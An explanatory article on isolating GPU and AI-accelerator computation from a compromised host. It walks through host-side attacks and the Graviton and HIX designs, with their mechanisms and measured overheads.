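# Isolating GPU and neural-network accelerator computation from a compromised host: Graviton, HIX, Telekine, GuardNN and related designs

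## How a host controls an accelerator, and what a compromised host can do

Confidential computing on accelerators means running a program on a graphics processor (GPU), a neural-network chip or another chip that computes for a host CPU, so that whoever controls the host can neither read nor alter the work. The host is the surrounding computer, including its CPU, operating system, drivers and, in a cloud, the hypervisor, which divides one machine among several virtual machines. A hospital that rents a cloud GPU to analyse scans hands both the scans and its model to somebody else's host. An administrator there, or an intruder who has taken over the operating system, can intercept what passes between the hospital and the GPU.

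CPUs had a solution to this problem much earlier, the trusted execution environment (TEE), which is hardware that isolates code and data from all other software on the machine, including privileged software. Arm's TrustZone, an early example, dates from 2004. The survey *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first formal work on accelerator TEEs to 2018 and analyses 51 designs, 41 of them from 2022 or later. The designs differ mainly in which parts of the machine the user must still trust, for reasons that stem from how an unprotected GPU works.

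### One matrix multiplication, from program to GPU and back

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) uses the example of a program that multiplies two matrices with CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computation on GPUs. Matrix A has M rows and N columns, B has N rows and K columns, and each of the M × K entries of the result C is a sum of N products. If all three are 2048 × 2048 matrices of four-byte numbers, the program sends 32 MB to the GPU, which performs about 8.6 billion multiplications and returns 16 MB.

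A program calls a runtime, a library in the same process, which turns each call into GPU commands. The driver, which is part of the operating system, manages the GPU's memory and sets up the command queues. On the GPU, the command processor receives the commands and passes them to copy engines, which move data, or to compute engines, which run GPU kernels. (A GPU kernel is a program that runs on the GPU and is unrelated to the operating system's kernel.) *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2017) points out that a GPU of this kind is wholly subordinate to the CPU that runs its driver, and most of what follows is a consequence of that.

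The host and the GPU exchange data in two ways, usually over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection for add-in devices. With memory-mapped input/output (MMIO), the GPU's registers and memory appear at ordinary addresses, so the CPU reads and writes them as it would its own memory. With direct memory access (DMA), the GPU reads or writes host memory without the CPU's involvement. MMIO alone gives a hostile host extensive access to the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that host administrators can freely read and change control registers and device memory on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, when its optional confidential mode is off.

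The program's first CUDA call creates a context, which holds the program's memory, queues and state. Each context has its own virtual addresses, and page tables in GPU memory translate these into physical pages, typically of 4 KB or 128 KB. The driver creates a channel, the only kind of queue through which commands can enter the GPU, and fills in the channel's page tables over MMIO. In the first attack, a malicious driver enters one physical page in both the victim's page tables and the attacker's. A kernel in the attacker's context can then read matrix A as if it were its own data, because the GPU's address translation correctly follows the false tables. Volos and colleagues consider this attack, called page aliasing, hard to stop without hardware support.

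Next the runtime loads the multiplication kernel, copying its code and constants into device memory by DMA. The host can substitute other code before the copy or overwrite the code afterwards through MMIO. The substitute could multiply correctly while also storing a second copy of the inputs where the host can read it, and the user could not detect this from the results.

The program then requests memory for A, B and C. The driver chooses the virtual addresses and the physical pages behind them, so it could again choose pages that another context can reach.

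To copy A and B in, the runtime places them in a buffer in host memory and sends the copy engine a source and a destination. The operating system can read or alter the matrices in the buffer, and it can misdirect the transfer. Many machines have an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), which translates the addresses a device uses for DMA and checks whether the device may access them. The IOMMU is meant to protect host memory from a faulty or malicious device. It doesn't protect the transfer from the operating system, which writes the IOMMU's tables. Zhu and colleagues also found that several major Linux distributions of the time shipped with Intel's IOMMU switched off.

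To launch a kernel, the runtime writes a group of commands into a command buffer. The commands give the address of the kernel's code, its starting point, the arrangement of threads, and parameters such as the locations of the three matrices. The runtime records the group's size and position in a second buffer, the ring buffer, and then writes to the PUT register over MMIO. The command processor fetches the group and updates the GET register to show that it has done so. A host that can write to these buffers can make the accelerator use the wrong matrix or run the wrong code. It can also drop a launch, repeat it, or change the order of two launches, and each of these corrupts a longer computation without reading or changing any data.

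After the kernel finishes, C is unencrypted in device memory. The host can read it there, or read or falsify it after the copy engine moves it to host memory. When the program frees its memory, the driver takes the pages back. If nothing clears them, their next owner can read what is left of all three matrices.

All these steps depend on the routing of PCIe traffic, which *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examines most closely. When software uses an MMIO address, the CPU recognises that the address belongs to a device and not to main memory. The PCIe root complex, the hardware that connects the CPU to its devices, then makes a packet and sends it on according to routing registers. The machine's startup firmware (BIOS) sets these registers at boot, but privileged software can rewrite them later. An attacker can therefore move the GPU's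 address region, send its packets elsewhere, or put a software imitation in the GPU's place. With an imitation in place, a user who tries to agree on a secret key with the GPU could end up agreeing on one with the attacker.

A host that can read none of this still sees when work arrives and how much there is. Gu and colleagues looked for such leaks on an H100 in confidential mode, which encrypts the data. They logged 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU's management processor. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took markedly longer, enough to reveal their size. Gu and colleagues rate this as only a potential channel, and it leaks only sizes on one control path. The timing attack on image classifiers that motivated Telekine, a design introduced below, revealed information about the content of a user's data.

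### What a CPU enclave protects

Several of the early accelerator designs build on Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE that creates a protected region, called an enclave, inside a process. The operating system still manages memory and schedules the process, but it cannot read the enclave's contents. SGX reserves part of main memory for enclave pages and records which virtual address belongs to each page. Whenever the processor looks up an address translation supplied by the operating system, it compares the result with this record and blocks the access if they disagree. This check prevents a malicious operating system from using the remapping attack that works against a GPU context. A separate engine encrypts enclave data on its way to the memory chips and detects later changes, including when current data is replaced with an older copy.

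Isolation is of little use to remote users unless they can tell that they are dealing with a real enclave running the right program. Attestation supplies the evidence. The processor computes a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the enclave's initial code and data, and signs a statement containing it, called a quote, with a key specific to that processor. The user checks the signature through Intel's verification service and compares the measurement with the expected one. If both are in order, user and enclave agree on a secret key, and the user sends the data under that key. (Newer TEEs such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a confidential VM, so that programs can move in without a rewrite.)

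The data travels under authenticated encryption, which hides the contents of each message and attaches a tag, a short checksum that only a holder of the key can compute. If anyone alters the message, the tag no longer matches. Sender and receiver usually also keep a counter that goes into the encryption of each message, so the receiver can detect messages that arrive twice or out of order. An observer can still see how long each message is and when it arrives.

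Putting the matrix program into an enclave does not fully protect its data if the GPU is left unchanged, because the matrices must leave the enclave to reach the GPU. Devices may not read protected memory, so the program has to place its data in an ordinary buffer outside. Gu and colleagues explain that this does no harm with a disk or a network card, because the program encrypts the data first and the device only stores or forwards it. But a GPU has to compute on the data, which must at some point exist unencrypted on the GPU.

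Suppose the enclave encrypts matrices A and B and a small kernel on the GPU decrypts them. The attacker can no longer read them from the buffer in host memory, but can wait for the decryption and then read device memory over MMIO or map the pages into another context. The key must also pass through a driver that could intercept it or present a false device. Commands need protection as much as data does, because a forged kernel launch can run any code on the decrypted matrices. Volos and colleagues say that a privileged attacker can easily recover the inputs and the result even when the program runs in an enclave. Something beyond the enclave must control access to the GPU's memory and commands, and the user needs proof of the GPU's identity, which the designs provide in different ways.

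### PixelVault: relying on the GPU as it is

An earlier project, *PixelVault* (Vasiliadis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2014), tried to keep a web server's cryptographic keys safe without new hardware, even after an attacker had taken over the whole host. It stored the keys on an ordinary NVIDIA graphics card, in places the host apparently could not reach.

PixelVault starts from a clean boot and launches a kernel that never ends. The master key exists only in the GPU's registers, small storage cells inside its processors that other software cannot address. The other keys are stored in GPU memory, encrypted under the master key. The kernel's code fits entirely in the instruction cache, the on-chip memory from which the GPU fetches instructions, so changing the copy in GPU memory should have no effect. The kernel watches a shared region of host memory for requests, decrypts the key it needs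 inside the registers, and writes back the result. Because GPUs of that generation ran a kernel to completion without interruption, the design assumes that an attacker could stop PixelVault but would lose the keys by doing so.

Zhu and colleagues tested the assumptions behind PixelVault and refuted three of them. First, they found undocumented MMIO registers that empty the instruction cache, which makes the GPU fetch whatever code is then in memory. They used this to make a matrix-addition kernel start subtracting while it ran. Locating the code in GPU memory took 3.1 seconds, which doesn't prevent the attack on a kernel meant to run indefinitely. Second, they used a modified debugger to read the registers of a kernel that had already ended, provided that another kernel from the same process was still running. An attacker could launch that other kernel on the second queue that PixelVault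 opens for data transfers. Third, PixelVault assumed that nobody could attach a debugger to a running kernel unless it had been compiled for debugging. This was true of the CUDA version PixelVault used, but a later version removed the restriction, and Zhu and colleagues were able to attach to a kernel performing AES encryption and read the key from its registers.

They ran these tests on stand-in programs, not on PixelVault itself, but PixelVault's secrecy fails if even one of the assumptions does. The debugger case may be the most telling, because what had looked like a property of the chip was a gap in NVIDIA's software, which NVIDIA then filled for good reasons. Zhu and colleagues concluded that GPUs cannot belong to a system's trusted computing base (TCB), meaning the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. This was a fair conclusion about GPUs at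 the time, but it does not cover a GPU whose manufacturer builds in isolation, or a host whose hardware blocks all of the attacker's access to MMIO.

### Who the attacker is

Attackers have very different powers, and a design that stops one may do nothing against another. *SoK* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of CPU TEEs, classifies attackers by the component each controls. Four cases matter most for accelerators.

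The privileged-software attacker is an operating system, hypervisor or driver that can do everything described in the matrix example. Schneider and colleagues treat an attacker who controls the boot process as a separate case, because false settings made before the TEE starts could undermine it.

Another tenant is a customer who shares the GPU and has no special rights on the host. The driver normally isolates tenants with channels and page tables, but some forms of sharing weaken this isolation. Jang and colleagues note that before the Volta generation, NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service merged kernels from different processes into one context, so one kernel could reach another's addresses. Data left in uncleared memory can also leak between tenants. A malicious host can also pose as a tenant and run its own kernels.

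An attacker with physical access can tap or tamper with the wires. Volos and colleagues assume an attacker who can listen on the host's memory bus and on PCIe, but they trust memory inside the GPU package because the connections there are very hard to reach. Jang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on PCIe and on GPU memory, a limitation they accept to leave the GPU unmodified. Whether accelerator memory also needs encryption depends largely on where that memory is. Schneider and colleagues found no TEE design that defends against attackers who open the chip itself.

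Side channels are indirect leaks that let an observer infer secrets from durations, sizes or patterns of access. Graviton and HIX both leave them out of scope, as do most commercial CPU TEEs. The makers of those TEEs refer users to general countermeasures, such as writing code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. This is a large omission for a cloud GPU, because the untrusted host is also best placed to measure timing.

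None of these designs guarantees that a job will finish, because the host can always refuse to run it or cut the power. They are meant only to prevent the host from learning anything or passing off a false result.

### Where each design places trust

Graviton (Volos et al.) modifies the GPU's command processor to check every change to the page tables, and the driver remains untrusted. HIX (Jang et al.) uses an unmodified GPU and relies on a modified CPU and PCIe root complex, with the critical part of the driver in an enclave. Telekine keeps the trusted software on the user's own machine and sends commands to a GPU that already has a TEE. The timing of these commands does not depend on the data.

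*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) describes three further designs that add a mediator or use isolation that existing CPUs already offer. HETEE uses a separate security controller to assign the accelerators in a server rack to secure or ordinary work. CRONUS divides the protected side of an Arm processor into isolated partitions, each for one kind of computation. Honeycomb runs on a machine with AMD's confidential VMs and checks GPU programs before they run. Its security depends on that check and on two small monitors that control all traffic to the GPU.

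In GuardNN, the neural-network accelerator is the only trusted component, so the host needs no TEE. This is unusual, as 42 of the 51 designs that Wang and colleagues surveyed rely heavily on a TEE in the CPU.

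## Graviton: isolation enforced inside the GPU

To stop page aliasing, Graviton allows only the GPU's command processor to write the page tables of a protected context. The driver still picks the virtual addresses and physical pages, but it has to send each change to the command processor, which keeps a record of each page's owner and rejects any change that conflicts with it.

The weakness that motivated Graviton remains. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA driver that still allocates the GPU's page tables and sets up the mappings.

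Graviton checks each memory mapping when it is made. Programs read and write memory far more often than the driver remaps it, so these checks are much less frequent than SGX's checks on every address translation. Checking every translation on a GPU would leave many of its cores idle, because GPUs are very sensitive to translation delays. Checking mappings also avoids the need to divide the GPU's memory permanently among contexts, which would waste whatever a context leaves unused and stop the channels of one program from sharing pages. Graviton therefore leaves the GPU's cores, memory management unit and memory controller unchanged. It adds functions to the command processor and to the unit that handles PCIe traffic, along with hardware for encryption and signatures.

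### Three regions of GPU memory

Graviton divides the GPU's memory into three regions. Host software can read and write the unprotected region over MMIO, as on any GPU. The driver uses this region for synchronisation and interrupt buffers, which hold nothing secret.

The protected region holds the page tables and programs' code and data. The driver knows the addresses in this region and can assign its pages to programs, but only the GPU's own engines can read or write those pages.

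The hidden region is reserved for the command processor and holds the ownership record and the encryption keys. The host cannot access it. The compute and copy engines cannot access it either, because no page table refers to it.

Simple range checks are enough to enforce these boundaries. The PCIe controller compares the address of each MMIO access with the region limits, and the command processor does the same for the addresses in mapping commands. Untrusted host software can set the region sizes at start-up. If it makes the protected region too small, nobody can create a protected context, but no data leaks.

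### Four rules and a table of owners

Volos and colleagues call a protected context a secure context. It consists of one or more secure channels, all tied to a public key that the user's runtime supplies. When the command processor creates the context, it generates a channel encryption key that only it and the runtime hold.

Suppose a physical page P holds something sensitive that belongs to context C. That includes the program's code and data, but also C's page tables and the other structures that describe its address space. Isolation then comes down to four invariants, conditions that must hold at all times:

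1. No channel of any other context can map P.
2. Nobody can unmap P without authorisation from the holder of C's channel encryption key.
3. Untrusted software on the host CPU cannot reach P over MMIO.
4. P's old contents are gone before a channel of another context can map it.

The range checks handle the third. The first two require the command processor to track the state of every page. It does this in a table called the Protected Memory Metadata, which is stored in the hidden region.

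The table has one entry for each 4 KB page. The entry records which channel owns the page, whether the page is FREE or MAPPED, and how many channels map it. It also contains a lock, which is set when unmapping needs the user's permission. Two more fields help manage the page tables. One maps a physical page back to its virtual address, and the other counts the entries in use in a page table, so that the command processor can detect when a locked table is empty and safe to remove.

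The table has one 8-byte entry for each 4 KB page. A GPU with 6 GB of memory has 1,572,864 pages, so its table takes 12 MB, or about 0.2% of the memory. The table grows in proportion to memory, so a GPU with 80 GB would need 160 MB.

### The commands that change an address space

A channel's address space has several layers. A channel descriptor holds the address of a page directory, the directory's entries point to page tables, and the page tables' entries map virtual pages to physical ones. The driver must use four new commands instead of writing these structures over MMIO: one creates the channel, two fill in the layers, and one removes everything.

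CH_CREATE takes a channel number, an address for the page directory and, for a secure channel, the user's public key. The command processor checks that the pages for the descriptor and the directory lie in the protected region and are FREE. It then marks them MAPPED, records the new channel as their owner and, for a secure channel, locks them. It also clears the directory, because an attacker could have filled those pages with false translations. It returns the channel encryption key, encrypted for the runtime, in a signed quote that lets the runtime check that the GPU is genuine.

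CH_PDE places a page table in the directory. The pages for the table must be FREE and in the protected region, or already belong to another channel of the same context. The command processor clears a new table before use. The command fails if it would displace a locked table that still has entries.

CH_PTE fills in the page table. In the matrix example, A occupies 16 MB, which is 4,096 small pages of 4 KB or 128 big pages of 128 KB. The driver proposes the physical pages, and the command processor checks that each is FREE or already belongs to the same context. If so, it writes the entries and flushes the GPU's cache of recent address translations. On an ordinary GPU the driver is responsible for this flush, so a malicious driver could skip it and leave a context with access to pages it no longer owns.

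CH_PTE also removes mappings, but for a locked page it requires a message authentication code (MAC), a keyed checksum. The runtime computes the MAC over the channel number, starting address and size, using the channel encryption key and a counter. The driver can forward the MAC but cannot create one, and the counter prevents it from reusing an old one.

CH_DESTROY destroys a whole channel and normally also requires a MAC. Volos and colleagues made an exception because a crashed program cannot authorise the command, and its memory would otherwise be unavailable until the next reset. The command processor accepts the command without a MAC, but clears every page used only by this channel before releasing it. It also flushes the caches, which might still hold copies of the old data.

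### A driver tries to read matrix A

Suppose page P holds part of matrix A and belongs to channel 7 of the user's secure context. The table lists P as MAPPED and LOCKED, with channel 7 as its owner. The attacker controls the driver and also runs its own program on the GPU through channel 9.

The attacker first tries the page-aliasing attack by sending a CH_PTE command that would map P into channel 9. P is not FREE, so the command processor compares the hashes of the two channels' public keys. The hashes differ, so the command fails. The page tables stay unchanged, and the driver reads an error code from a register.

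Next the attacker tries to get P released so that channel 9 can claim it. Unmapping P requires a MAC under the user's key, which the attacker doesn't have. Removing the entire page table with CH_PDE fails because that table is locked and has entries. The PCIe controller blocks writes to the page table over MMIO. CH_DESTROY without authorisation does give the attacker P, but P then contains only zeros and the user's program has lost its context.

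The driver could try a subtler attack earlier, when the user's program first asks for memory, by placing A in the unprotected region and reading it there. CH_PTE has to permit such mappings in secure channels because the synchronisation buffers need them. Each successful CH_PTE therefore returns a summary of what it mapped, including the total number of pages and the number in the protected region, with a MAC that the driver cannot forge. The runtime expects all 4,096 of A's pages to be protected, and it can stop before copying any data if the summary shows fewer.

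The attacker could also create another channel under the user's public key, which is not secret. All channels of a secure context share one channel encryption key, so the new channel could legitimately map P. But the command processor accepts only commands encrypted under that key, which the attacker sees only in encrypted form, so the attacker could not send the channel any useful commands.

Graviton makes these checks only when a mapping changes. Lin and colleagues altered page tables without any mapping command by causing bit flips in GDDR6 memory with error correction off, and checks like Graviton's would not detect this. Graviton was designed for GPUs with memory stacked inside the package, and Lin and colleagues know of no demonstrated attack on that type of memory.

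### Why the driver needs channels of its own

The design so far gives the driver no way to send CH_PTE and the other mapping commands. Commands reach the GPU only through channels, and a secure channel accepts only commands encrypted with a key that the driver must not have.

Graviton provides bootstrap channels for this purpose. The driver sets them up the old way, over MMIO, with their page tables in the unprotected region. When the driver registers a channel, the command processor recognises it as a bootstrap channel by the location of its descriptor.

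A bootstrap channel cannot send work to the compute or copy engines, which could otherwise read protected memory on the driver's behalf. It also cannot configure another bootstrap channel. Otherwise, an attacker could declare a secure context's pages to be a bootstrap channel's page tables, then use CH_PDE and CH_PTE to overwrite them while appearing to do ordinary memory management.

### Secure copy and secure launch

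The commands protect memory on the GPU, while a modified CUDA runtime transfers A and B there and makes sure the multiplication kernel starts with the right inputs. The runtime runs in a CPU enclave or on a machine on the user's premises. Programmers use it through secure versions of the CUDA calls for allocating memory, copying memory and launching kernels.

The runtime encrypts each group of commands together with a counter, using the channel encryption key. If the host drops, repeats or reorders a group, the counter no longer matches and authentication fails. Wang and colleagues criticise Graviton for protecting single commands without verifying their sequence, which they say would let a malicious host insert or reorder steps of a neural network. This seems too strong for commands within one channel, since the host cannot forge a valid command or move one without being detected. The criticism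 is stronger when a program spreads its work over several channels, each with its own counter. It also matters when the owner of a model and the owner of the data distrust each other, because Graviton gives control of the context to whoever holds the key.

Copying matrix A involves a small decryption kernel on the GPU, and the first step is to get that kernel there intact:

1. The runtime allocates protected memory and copies the decryption kernel into it unencrypted. The kernel contains no secrets, so it only matters that nobody has changed it. A further command, CH_MEASURE, returns an authenticated fingerprint of those pages, and the runtime compares this with the fingerprint it computed itself.
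2. The runtime encrypts A with a fresh key and places the result in ordinary host memory.
3. An encrypted command tells the copy engine to transfer this data to A's place in protected memory.
4. A second encrypted command launches the decryption kernel and gives it A's address, the fresh key and the expected authentication tag.
5. The kernel computes the tag from the data it finds. Only if the two tags agree does it decrypt A, overwriting the encrypted version.

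The host can still make the copy engine fetch the wrong bytes from host memory by DMA, but then the tags will not match. Because steps 2 to 5 run in software, users can switch encryption schemes without new hardware. Step 1 happens once, when the program loads its kernels, and later copies reuse the decryption kernel. Results also return to the host encrypted.

For a secure launch, the runtime uses secure copy to send the multiplication kernel's code and constants to the GPU, as it did with A, and then starts the kernel with an encrypted command containing its parameters. This prevents the host from substituting a kernel that leaks the inputs or redirecting the launch to a different matrix.

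When the program finishes with A, the runtime first overwrites the matrix on the GPU and then issues the MAC that allows the driver to unmap its pages. Programs that overlap copying and computing need several channels on the same data. For such programs, the driver maps A's pages into a second channel of the context, and the runtime compares a hash of the physical addresses to confirm that they are A's pages.

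Putting the runtime in an enclave also blocks the debugger attack that Zhu and colleagues used to read keys from a running GPU kernel, because debugging has to be enabled through the runtime, which the attacker no longer controls.

### Performance on emulated hardware

Volos and colleagues emulated the new commands on ordinary NVIDIA cards, using open-source versions of the runtime and driver, because no existing GPU had these commands and the command processors of the GPUs they had were not programmable. The emulator split each command into 32-bit pieces and sent each piece to the GPU in a way that triggered an interrupt on the host. A handler in the host's driver then reassembled the command, made the checks and updated the GPU's memory over PCIe. They used the prototype to measure speed and show that the software works with the new interface, but it was not secure because the checks ran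 on the host, which is untrusted in Graviton's threat model.

The emulation makes the mapping commands slower than they would be in hardware, because every lookup in the ownership table has to cross PCIe. But the figures also leave out any overhead an enclave would add, because Volos and colleagues left porting the application and the runtime to SGX for later. These two errors skew the results in opposite directions, and the measurements don't show which is larger.

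Some operations became much slower under Graviton. Creating a context took 253 milliseconds instead of 78, mostly because the runtime had to generate an RSA key pair, and loading a module of GPU code took 85 milliseconds instead of under 2, but programs do both rarely. Allocating memory, which some programs do constantly, went from about 0.02 to 0.19 milliseconds for small pages, although much of that increase came from the emulation. Big pages took longer to check than small ones because Graviton records ownership in units of 4 KB. Mapping eight big pages means checking 256 entries, which took 297 microseconds, compared with 14 for eight small pages.

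The main results for whole applications come from an NVIDIA GTX Titan Black with 6 GB of memory. The first experiment trained a small image classifier on Cifar-10, which contains 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. With protection, initialisation took 73% longer, testing 57% longer and training 53% longer, while accuracy stayed the same.

Authenticating commands accounted for 66% of the slowdown in testing and 77% in training. The network launches many short kernels, one for each layer and batch, and each launch needs its own encrypted commands, which the prototype decrypted in software. Volos and colleagues estimated the effect of a hardware decryption engine in the command processor by sending the commands unencrypted and adding a delay taken from published figures for such an engine. Under that assumption, the overhead for the whole Cifar-10 run falls to 17%.

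The second test trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Training ran 33% slower. The autoencoder's layers need less computation than the image classifier's, so secure copying makes up a larger share of each step.

BlackScholes, a program that prices financial options, was 26% slower for a different reason. It runs one long kernel per batch, so authenticating commands adds little time, and the overhead of isolation comes mainly from creating the context and loading the module. According to the figures above, those two operations add about a quarter of a second. This overhead is fixed, so it would be negligible in a job that runs for hours.

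Volos and colleagues summarise the overhead as 17–33%. The lower figure, for Cifar-10, depends on an engine that they modelled but did not build. Without it, the same workload ran more than 50% slower. In their conference talk, they tied the overhead to the ratio between computation and data transfer, which fits the MNIST result well. But for the image classifier, the number of launches mattered at least as much.

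### Limits of the design

Since the driver cannot access protected pages, it can no longer move them together to make room. Free memory in the protected region may become fragmented, and Volos and colleagues leave hardware support for compaction to future work. Denial of service remains possible in several ways, the simplest being the unauthorised CH_DESTROY.

The exclusion of side channels has drawn more serious criticism. Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Telekine*, wrote that the GPU TEEs proposed until then "fail to address very real side-channel concerns". Graviton hides the contents of commands from the host, but the host still sees when each one is sent. Information can also leak to other tenants, because Graviton allows contexts from different users to share a GPU, including its caches.

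Two of Graviton's designers later gave up this kind of sharing. In *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) describe a TEE for a Graphcore neural-network chip. It assigns the entire chip to one job until the job ends, so an attacker cannot run anything alongside the victim. They argue that this is practical because most AI jobs need at least one whole accelerator. If they are right, much of Graviton's page-by-page bookkeeping is unnecessary for such jobs, though it remains useful for small jobs that would leave most of a GPU idle.

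Graviton depends on a trusted runtime in a host enclave, a dependence that Graviton's designers hoped to remove in their 2018 paper. Host software directs a GPU's computation from launch to launch, so the user has to trust that software. An attacker who extracts the channel encryption key from the enclave can send the GPU any command the user could send. In the later design, for the Graphcore chip, a compiler fixes the whole schedule in advance, including all data transfers, so Vaswani and colleagues could run training jobs without a TEE in the host CPU.

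Graviton covers only a single GPU. A model too large for one GPU's memory would need secure communication between several GPUs, which Volos and colleagues leave to future work.

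## HIX: an unmodified GPU behind a locked path from the CPU

Graviton protects only GPUs built with a new command processor, so a cloud provider cannot apply it to the cards it already owns. HIX (Heterogeneous Isolated Execution), by Jang and colleagues, modifies the CPU instead of the GPU. It relies on the fact that host software can reach the GPU's registers and memory only through the CPU. If the CPU blocks an access, the PCIe root complex sends no packet, and the GPU needs no defence of its own against that software.

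HIX therefore gives sole control of the GPU to one SGX enclave, called the GPU enclave. The driver functions that control the GPU move from the operating system into this enclave, and the hardware lets only this enclave use the GPU's MMIO addresses. The rest of the driver stays in the operating system and does harmless jobs, such as assigning virtual addresses. Users run their programs in their own enclaves, which send requests to the GPU enclave. Unlike Graviton, in which the GPU checks commands from an untrusted driver, HIX relies on a trusted driver, and the GPU executes whatever commands arrive.

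### Registering an owner

SGX creates an ordinary enclave with the processor instruction ECREATE and adds each of its memory pages with EADD. HIX introduces a counterpart to each instruction.

EGCREATE ties a GPU to an enclave. The enclave identifies the GPU by its PCIe bus, device and function numbers. The processor stores these numbers with the enclave's identifier in a table called the GPU enclave control structure (GECS). The processor accepts the request only if the GPU is physically present and no other enclave owns it.

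EGADD then registers the GPU's addresses. Each call pairs a virtual address in the enclave with a physical address in the GPU's MMIO region. The processor checks that both lie in the proper range and records the pair in a second table, the trusted GPU MMIO region table (TGMR). Both tables are in the part of main memory that SGX reserves for enclaves, on pages that no software can read or write. Before accepting any work, the GPU enclave verifies the GPU's firmware and resets the GPU, which removes any program an attacker may have left running on it.

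### Four checks and a frozen address map

The operating system still writes the CPU's page tables, so it could try to map the GPU's memory into its own address space or point the GPU enclave's command buffer at a page of main memory it controls. HIX stops both attempts when the CPU loads an address translation.

The CPU keeps recent translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). When it needs one that is missing, the hardware reads the page table, and for the GPU's MMIO region it makes four comparisons before it accepts the entry:

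1. The identifier of the running enclave matches the owner in the GECS.
2. The virtual address in the new entry is the one that the GPU enclave requested.
3. The same virtual address is in the TGMR.
4. The physical address matches the one that the TGMR pairs with it.

If the operating system maps the GPU's memory for itself, it fails the ownership check because it is not the GPU enclave. If it redirects the enclave's command buffer, the physical address no longer matches the TGMR. The CPU denies access in both cases.

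SGX protects enclave memory the same way, using different tables. The checks run on the CPU and only when the driver accesses the device, so they don't delay GPU kernels. Graviton avoids checking the GPU's own address translations because doing so would be slower.

A packet with the correct physical address may still not reach the GPU, because privileged software can rewrite the PCIe routing registers. In their conference talk, Jang and colleagues show an attacker swapping the GPU's address range with that of an untrusted device. The GPU enclave's commands then go to the untrusted device, even though all four comparisons succeed.

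EGCREATE therefore also switches on MMIO lockdown. From then on, the root complex discards any configuration request that would change the address map or routing of the GPU, or of any device on the path to it. An attacker could still set up a false route before the lockdown begins. To expose this, HIX includes the values of the routing registers in the GPU enclave's measurement, the fingerprint that remote users check.

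Software normally finds the size of a device's address region by writing all ones to the register that holds the region's address. The lockdown blocks this write even though it is harmless, so Jang and colleagues suggest making an exception for it.

### One copy from the user's enclave to the GPU

Before the user's enclave sends the 16 MB matrix A from the earlier example, it and the GPU enclave verify each other through SGX's local attestation, which works between enclaves on the same machine. The two enclaves and the GPU then agree on a key by Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method for deriving a shared secret over a channel that others can read. Each user gets a different key.

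The GPU enclave could write A into GPU memory over the protected MMIO path, but MMIO is slow for large amounts of data. DMA is faster, but it needs a buffer outside the enclave, within the operating system's reach. So A travels under authenticated encryption:

1. The user's enclave sends the GPU enclave an encrypted request that includes the size of A.
2. The GPU enclave decrypts the request and accepts it.
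3. The user's enclave encrypts A, writes it to memory that both processes share, and notifies the GPU enclave.
4. The GPU enclave writes a copy command to the GPU's command buffer over MMIO. The GPU fetches the encrypted matrix by DMA straight from the shared memory.
5. The GPU enclave launches a small kernel that decrypts A in GPU memory, and tells the user's enclave that the copy is complete.

The authentication tag reveals altered data, and a counter reveals replayed messages. A kernel on the GPU encrypts the results before they leave, and they return by the same route in reverse.

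Because all three parties hold the same key, HIX copies A only once and encrypts it only once. A more obvious design would have the GPU enclave copy A into its own memory, decrypt it, re-encrypt it under a second key, and copy it to the GPU. HIX also splits large blocks into chunks and encrypts the next chunk while the previous one is in transit.

The decryption kernel resembles the one in Graviton. Graviton encrypts each command for the command processor, but the unmodified GPU in HIX cannot decrypt commands, so HIX sends them unencrypted over a path that no other software can use.

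### Why a killed enclave takes the GPU with it

The operating system schedules processes and can kill the GPU enclave at any time, including while decrypted matrices are in GPU memory. If the GPU then became free, the attacker could register it to their own GPU enclave and read the matrices.

HIX prevents this by leaving the dead enclave's entries in the GECS and the TGMR. The GPU stays registered to that enclave, and EGCREATE does not accept a new owner. No software can reach the GPU until a cold boot (a full shutdown and restart), which clears both tables and the GPU's memory and registers. To get the GPU back without a reboot, the operating system must request it from the running GPU enclave. The enclave then aborts all work, clears the GPU's data, hands the device over and notifies its users that they can no longer trust it.

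Graviton recovers from a crashed program more easily than HIX because its command processor can wipe the program's pages. HIX has no trusted component on the GPU, so if the driver's enclave dies, nothing trusted is left to wipe them and the machine must be rebooted. In *CRONUS*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2022) measured about two minutes for a full reboot of their test system. A reboot also stops every other job on the machine, including jobs on other accelerators. This does not weaken HIX's secrecy, and a malicious host can always deny service anyway. But it is a real problem for an honest provider, because an ordinary driver crash forces the same reboot as an attack.

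### Performance on an emulated machine

No processor had the new instructions, so Jang and colleagues ran their software in a virtual machine and modified the hypervisor to carry out EGCREATE, EGADD and the translation checks. An emulated PCIe root port enforced the lockdown. The GPU was a real GeForce GTX 580 with 1.5 GB of memory. They chose this old card because they built the GPU enclave from Gdev, open-source CUDA software that did not support newer ones. They used unmodified Gdev as the unprotected baseline. The host CPU supported SGX, so the user's program and the driver ran in enclaves, unlike in Graviton's evaluation.

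The simplest tests added and multiplied square matrices of integers. Times are in milliseconds, and "extra" is the difference between HIX and Gdev.

| Matrix side | Data copied | Addition, Gdev | Addition, HIX | Extra | Multiplication, Gdev | Multiplication, HIX | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 48 MB | 251 | 259 | 8 | 511 | 521 | 10 |
| 4,096 | 192 MB | 433 | 729 | 296 | 2,580 | 2,880 | 300 |
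| 8,192 | 768 MB | 1,181 | 2,621 | 1,440 | 18,167 | 19,609 | 1,442 |
| 11,264 | 1,452 MB | 2,081 | 4,881 | 2,800 | 44,919 | 47,770 | 2,851 |

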